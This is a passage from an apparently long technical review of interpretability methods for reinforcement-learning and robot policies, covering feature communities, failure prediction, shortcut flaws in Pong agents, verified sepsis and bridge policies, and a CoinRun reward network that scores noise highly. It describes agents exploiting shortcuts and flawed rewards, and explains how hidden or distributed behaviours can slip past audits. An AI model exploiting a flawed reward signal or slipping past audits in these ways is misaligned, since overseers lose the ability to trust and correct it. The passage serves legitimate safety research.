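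Groups of features can also be less precise than their members. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a small transformer agent that sorts objects into four buckets. One of two hidden rules assigns each shape to a bucket, and the agent must infer the rule from rejected moves. One feature was active when the agent sent a circle to a particular bucket at the start of an episode. That move succeeded about half the time, as expected when the agent has to guess the rule.

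For each bucket, Tan and colleagues then collected all the features that were right at least 80% of the time when active. Every time the agent chose that bucket, at least one feature in the group was active. But when any feature in the group was active, the agent had chosen the bucket only 51% of the time on average. The features' correct activations overlapped, but their mistakes fell on different decisions and added up. A researcher who finds a community of features should therefore test the group itself, even if each member has a clear meaning.

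### Robot policies

The largest agents researchers have examined this way are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Most learn by imitating demonstrations instead of by reinforcement learning, but the trained models are still policies. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* found directions in two such models that correspond to how fast and which way a robot moves, and changing them altered what the robots did.

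The main doubt is whether the features are general. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found features for movements and objects, but most were active only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes. At most one in ten was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in 200. They also found that fine-tuning on small datasets increases this memorisation. Communities in a graph of memorised features would mostly correspond to individual episodes, so they would be useless in a new environment.

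*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* disputes the conclusion. Swann and colleagues had averaged all the tokens of a frame before training their autoencoder. The later study trained on each token separately and kept a feature's name only if it still fitted on new episodes. Many of the names held up, including on a task left out of the analysis. No individual neuron in OpenVLA passed the same test for any concept, which suggests that a graph of its neurons would be very hard to label. Two autoencoders trained from different random starts shared 81% to 83% of their named features, so most of the nodes in a feature graph wouldn't depend on the starting point.

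The names don't always predict what a feature does. In OpenVLA, forcing a single feature to stay strongly active moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 movement concepts. In another model, π0.5, the same intervention moved the arm the opposite way. Activating the feature for movement along one axis cut the share of steps with that movement from 36% to 6%. This is again the difference between upstream and downstream similarity, so a community that is active whenever the arm moves right could be pushing it left.

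*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) examines six models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and finds that the visual pathway dominates the choice of actions. If so, communities in such a model may reflect what the camera shows more than what the robot is about to do.

Features can also help predict failure. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, recorded 500 attempts by OpenVLA at ten household tasks, about half of them successful. To estimate when each failed attempt passed the point of no return, they restored saved states and let the policy continue from them. Before that point, a predictor based on sparse features ranked a failing attempt above a successful one 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A predictor based on ordinary activations reached 65%, a difference well within the uncertainty. At the strictest alarm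 setting, the sparse-feature predictor caught a third of failures in time and raised false alarms on 14% of successes.

Rogers and colleagues also identified single features associated with failure. Of the 30 attempts in which one of these features was most active, 29 failed. It is unclear what the features represent, because the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. OpenVLA succeeded at putting two moka pots on the stove only 12% of the time, so a feature that merely recognises that task would also seem to predict failure. The feature with 29 failures is more convincing, since those failures came from four tasks.

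Rogers and colleagues and the failure-detection study both name and test features one at a time, without grouping them by co-activation. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses a trained classifier to sort features into types, based on measures such as how many episodes a feature appears in and how long it stays active. Two features of the same type may never be active together, so these types aren't communities.

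Clustering would be worth trying here because some failures are visible only in combinations of features. In one example from the failure-detection study, the feature for "about to close the gripper" is active while the feature for "gripper near the bowl" is not, though each behaves normally by itself. A researcher could build one graph from successful attempts and another from failures, using the same features as nodes, and look for links that are strong in the first graph and missing from the second.

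## Finding flaws in a trained policy

Developers would like to use these methods to find dangerous behaviour that is hard to notice by watching an agent. The clearest flaw these methods have exposed so far is in agents that play Pong, and other researchers had already found it using a different method.

### The Pong agent

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can score well by watching that paddle instead of the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) found that agents that play from the screen do this. Maps of the pixels that influenced the agent's choices looked sensible, but when the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agent couldn't catch the ball.

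Delfosse and colleagues fixed the flaw with a different kind of agent. It lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations such as the distance between two of them, and uses a decision tree to pick an action. Every quantity in the tree has a name, so a person can remove the distance to the opponent from the tree's inputs and train the agent without it.

Soligo and colleagues found the same dependence in agents trained with their connection penalty. Their agent receives six numbers: the heights of the two paddles, and the ball's position and velocity along each axis. The penalty and pruning reduced its network from 435 parameters to 37, and the smaller network achieved a perfect average score of 21. A person can check every connection in a network that small, and the input for the opponent's paddle still had strong connections.

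The researchers then retrained the agent without the opponent's position. Scores varied more between runs at low penalties, but the agents could still win every game.

Sparsity made the flaw visible. Community detection played no part, because the agent had only one module. The sparsity penalty may also have strengthened the agent's dependence on the opponent's paddle, since it favours using few connections and the heights of the ball and the paddle are almost interchangeable in training. The screen-playing agents show that the flaw can arise without the penalty, but a 37-parameter network may depend on the paddle more heavily than the 435-parameter network would.

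A different opponent could return the ball at speeds and angles that the retrained agent rarely met in training. Soligo and colleagues are therefore only partly right to argue that the agent must be robust to a different opponent because it can't see the opponent. They didn't test the agent against a different opponent.

### Simpler ways to find the flaw

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) test for such shortcuts by editing the game's memory while it runs, without looking inside the network. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is heading towards the agent, which shouldn't make the game harder. Across 17 Atari games with similar changes, most of them simplifications, every type of agent they tested did worse overall. In a study with 128 people, the players adapted far better.

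Without changing the environment, a researcher could show explicitly that an agent with six named inputs relies on shortcuts, although Blüml and colleagues argue that changing it is the only way. The researcher could replace the opponent's position with its value from a random moment in another game and count how often the agent's action changes. Repeating this for all six inputs would take very little time and wouldn't require anyone to suspect the opponent's paddle in advance.

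A co-activation graph would probably have been less useful than either test. The ball and the opponent's paddle move together so closely that neurons tracking either one would almost certainly be in the same community as both inputs, so the graph can't show which input the agent uses. The weight graph does show this, because only one of the inputs has a strong connection to each neuron.

The co-activation graph would at least show that the two inputs rarely vary separately, which is a good reason to test the agent when they do. But a researcher could also find this by correlating the six inputs directly.

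### A sepsis policy and a bridge policy

Two case studies from 2026 combine verification with explanations based on input features to look for flaws in a trained policy. Both use COOL-MC to build the policy's Markov chain and Storm to verify it, but neither analyses communities.

In the first, Gross trained a policy to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a model based on about 17,000 patient records. The policy receives 47 measurements and chooses among five dose levels of fluids and five of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Gross first trained it to copy an optimal policy that Storm had computed, then trained it further with PPO while a filter replaced any action that wasn't optimal.

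The second study, *COOL-MC*, examines a policy that maintains three bridges for 20 years. Each year, the policy chooses between doing nothing, minor repairs, major repairs and replacement for each bridge, with a budget of 10 units every four years. Storm found these probabilities:

| Event | Trained policy | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| The sepsis patient survives | 87.51% | 87.51% |
| Any bridge fails | 3.55% | 0% |
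| Any bridge reaches critical condition | 11.9% | 0% |
| Any bridge reaches poor condition | 36.2% | 0% |

Verification alone found no flaw in the sepsis policy, since no policy does better in this model. The warning came from two tests of the policy's inputs. In the first, Gross removed each input in turn and verified the policy again, as in the taxi experiment. In the second, Gross shuffled each input's values between states and measured how much the chosen actions changed. Removing the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours reduced survival the most, and the shuffling test ranked that input as the most important in 93.4% of states.

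Gross concludes that the policy mostly bases the next dose on the last one rather than on the patient's condition, and may therefore generalise badly. This concern is reasonable, but the study doesn't test it on other patients. In this model, even the worst possible policy has a survival rate of 63.3%, so removing an input can't reduce survival by more than about 24 percentage points. The drop measured in the model may not reflect the harm elsewhere. The ranking also depends on how the inputs are scaled, because an input with a large range can dominate the network's sums. A more direct test would give patients in the same condition different dosing histories and check whether the policy still treats them well.

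The bridge policy is clearly not optimal. The deterioration rates are artificial and the study trained only one policy, so 3.55% isn't an estimate for real bridges. One experiment always gave the policy a date from the last four of the 20 years, whatever the real year, and the probability of failure rose to 7.5%. Apparently the policy had learned to save money on repairs near the end, when it would no longer be penalised for later failures. This is a real flaw if someone might keep using the policy after year 20. A plot of repair spending by year might also have revealed it.

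Another finding is less convincing. The policy's output was more sensitive to the condition of bridge 1 than to that of the other two, even when bridge 2 was the one in poor condition. *COOL-MC* describes this as a bias that may leave bridge 3 poorly covered. But the policy most often chooses minor repairs for bridges 1 and 2 and major repairs for bridge 3. If bridge 3 gets major repairs by default, the policy has less need to respond to its condition. Using Storm to calculate a separate failure probability for each bridge could settle this.

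The study also describes the policy's spending as conservative, because the policy has only about a one-in-a-million chance of ever using up its budget. That low chance may instead result from how the simulator handles requests for repairs the policy can't afford. It replaces them with the first affordable action on its list, which is to do nothing. The policy's most common choice costs 4 units, so two such choices reduce a budget of 10 to 2. The simulator would replace a third with doing nothing, so the bridges would get no repairs that year and the budget would never reach zero. Counting the states in which the policy requests more than it can afford would show whether this happens.

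These studies suggest that a developer should start with the inputs if they have names. A doctor can immediately assess the claim "the policy depends on the last fluid dose", whereas the developer must first label a community of 200 neurons and then test the label. Removing an input also gives an exact probability without requiring the developer to choose a threshold, null model or clustering algorithm.

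Communities could still help with redundant inputs. If two measurements contain the same information, removing just one may do no harm, even if the policy depends heavily on that information. Testing every pair of the 47 sepsis inputs would require 1,081 more verifications. A researcher could instead group inputs that vary together and remove each group as a whole. Communities might also be more useful for agents that play from pixels, because individual pixels have no stable meaning.

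### Auditing modules and verifying them separately

Soligo and colleagues suggest that modules could make it easier to audit a policy or verify it formally. In an audit, a developer would work out what each module does and disable or repair any that cause problems.

The experiments provide some evidence that people can identify what a module does, since disabling a module usually suppressed movement along one axis. There is less evidence that disabling a module makes an agent safer, since it led to more crashes per episode in the 3D obstacle task.

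The MiniGrid diagrams also show a risk of the training method. As the connection penalty increased in the obstacle tasks, the modules became fully independent, but the networks also relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles. At still higher penalties, they used only the goal's position, so they could avoid obstacles only by luck. An auditor would notice immediately that the obstacle inputs had no connections, but might also be reassured by the clean separation between modules.

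Verifying modules separately could, in principle, greatly reduce the number of inputs to check. In the 4×4 obstacle task, the agent receives two coordinates for the goal and two for each of three balls. Each of the eight coordinates can take seven values, from −3 to 3, so there are at most 7⁸, or about 5.8 million, combinations. If one module used only the four horizontal coordinates and the other only the four vertical ones, a verifier would need to check at most 2 × 7⁴ = 4,802 combinations.

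However, the most important safety properties, such as avoiding the balls, involve both modules, and the agent chooses its move by comparing their scores. Suppose the horizontal module always gives "right" a score below 3 when moving right might be dangerous. This guarantees safety only if some safe action always scores at least 3 in those states, which the horizontal module can't ensure by itself.

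Modules can also share inputs, as in the key task, where average isolation was only 0.82 even at the strongest penalty tested. A verifier would have to give both modules the same value for each shared input and account for any other connections between them.

Soligo and colleagues didn't do this kind of verification. It would help little with the small policies in these studies, which existing tools can already verify as a whole. For example, building and checking the bridge policy's chain of 27,856 states took 51 seconds. Larger agents would benefit more, but it is less certain that their modules would separate cleanly.

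### A reward network that gives high scores to noise

*Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) describes a case where inspecting a network helped reveal a serious flaw but did not explain it. The networks in this case predict rewards instead of choosing actions in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Each network receives two consecutive frames and should predict a reward of 10 if the agent reaches the coin and 0 otherwise.

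Both networks did well on new frames from the ordinary game. Always guessing the average reward gives a mean squared error of 0.92. The error was 0.046 for a network that went through the training data 15 times and 0.038 for one that went through it 40 times. Filan then gave them edited frames and random noise:

| Input | Correct reward | Average prediction, 15 passes | Average prediction, 40 passes |
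|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches the coin, unedited | 10 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Agent and coin moved to the left | 10 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Agent jumps up to a coin above it | 10 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Two different noise images | 0 | 7.3 | 40.1 |
| The same noise image twice | 0 | 9.9 | 70.5 |

The network with the lower test error gave much higher scores to noise, so ordinary test performance was a poor guide to this flaw. An agent that used such a network as its goal might try to fill its view with noise instead of collecting coins.

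Filan got the idea of feeding noise to the network from inspecting it. A search for images with the highest predicted reward had produced strange coloured patterns, with an average prediction of about 700. These looked a little like noise, so Filan tried real noise, which confirmed the flaw. Anyone could have run this much simpler test without inspecting the network, but inspection can still be useful for suggesting what to test.

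It was less successful at explaining how the networks calculate the reward. Filan trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict the distance between the agent and the coin from a layer's activations. When the coin was nearby, guessing the average distance gave an error of 1.83. In the network with 15 passes, a probe of a middle layer reduced this to 0.86, but a probe of the last hidden layer reduced it only to 1.82. The network seems to represent the distance roughly in the middle layer, but not in a simple form just before it predicts the reward.

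Filan also tried adding high-scoring artificial images to the training data, labeled with the correct reward of 0. The new network predicted almost no reward for noise, but it still predicted too little for a coin above the agent, an average of only 0.03. Filan didn't look for communities in these reward networks, so the case doesn't show whether doing so would have helped.

### What a community map can miss

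Like an ordinary test set, a co-activation graph only shows how the network behaves in the recorded states. Suppose the grid agent has a neuron that forces it to move left in one unusual arrangement of balls and outputs 0 otherwise. If the recording doesn't include that arrangement, the neuron's output never varies, so it has no edges. The map could be completely stable and pass every ablation test on those states even though the dangerous neuron isn't in any community.

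Recording the arrangement once may not help much if the neurons involved are also used in ordinary behavior. If two otherwise uncorrelated neurons both rise five standard deviations above their averages in one state out of 10,000, that state adds only about 25/10,000, or 0.0025, to their correlation.

A model checker solves this problem for states that the policy can reach in the model, but not for situations that the model leaves out. The weight graph offers another partial solution because it includes neurons that were silent in the recording. A researcher could list the silent neurons that have strong outgoing connections and search for inputs that activate them. Some of these neurons will be harmless or even useful, such as one that makes the agent avoid a rare kind of collision, so deleting them all would be risky.

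A behaviour can also be spread over every community. Suppose the agent wrongly moves right in some state because each of ten communities adds 0.2 to the score for "right", for a total of 2. If "right" needs at least 1 point from them to win, disabling any one community leaves 1.8, and the agent still moves right. The researcher would have to disable six communities together to stop the behaviour, and tests of single communities or pairs would suggest that none of them mattered.

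Results from image classifiers show that this concern is realistic. Hod and colleagues found that disabling a cluster usually affected the classes more evenly than disabling a random group. Filan reports a slight exception in networks trained without dropout or an L2 penalty, where three of four clustering methods found groups more specific to certain classes than random groups were. The largest average was only 1.08, where 1 means no difference.

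For an agent, a better measure would be how much each community contributes to the gap between the chosen action's score and the next-best score. In the example, this would show ten small contributions in the same direction. But the researcher would first need to find a state where the agent makes the mistake.
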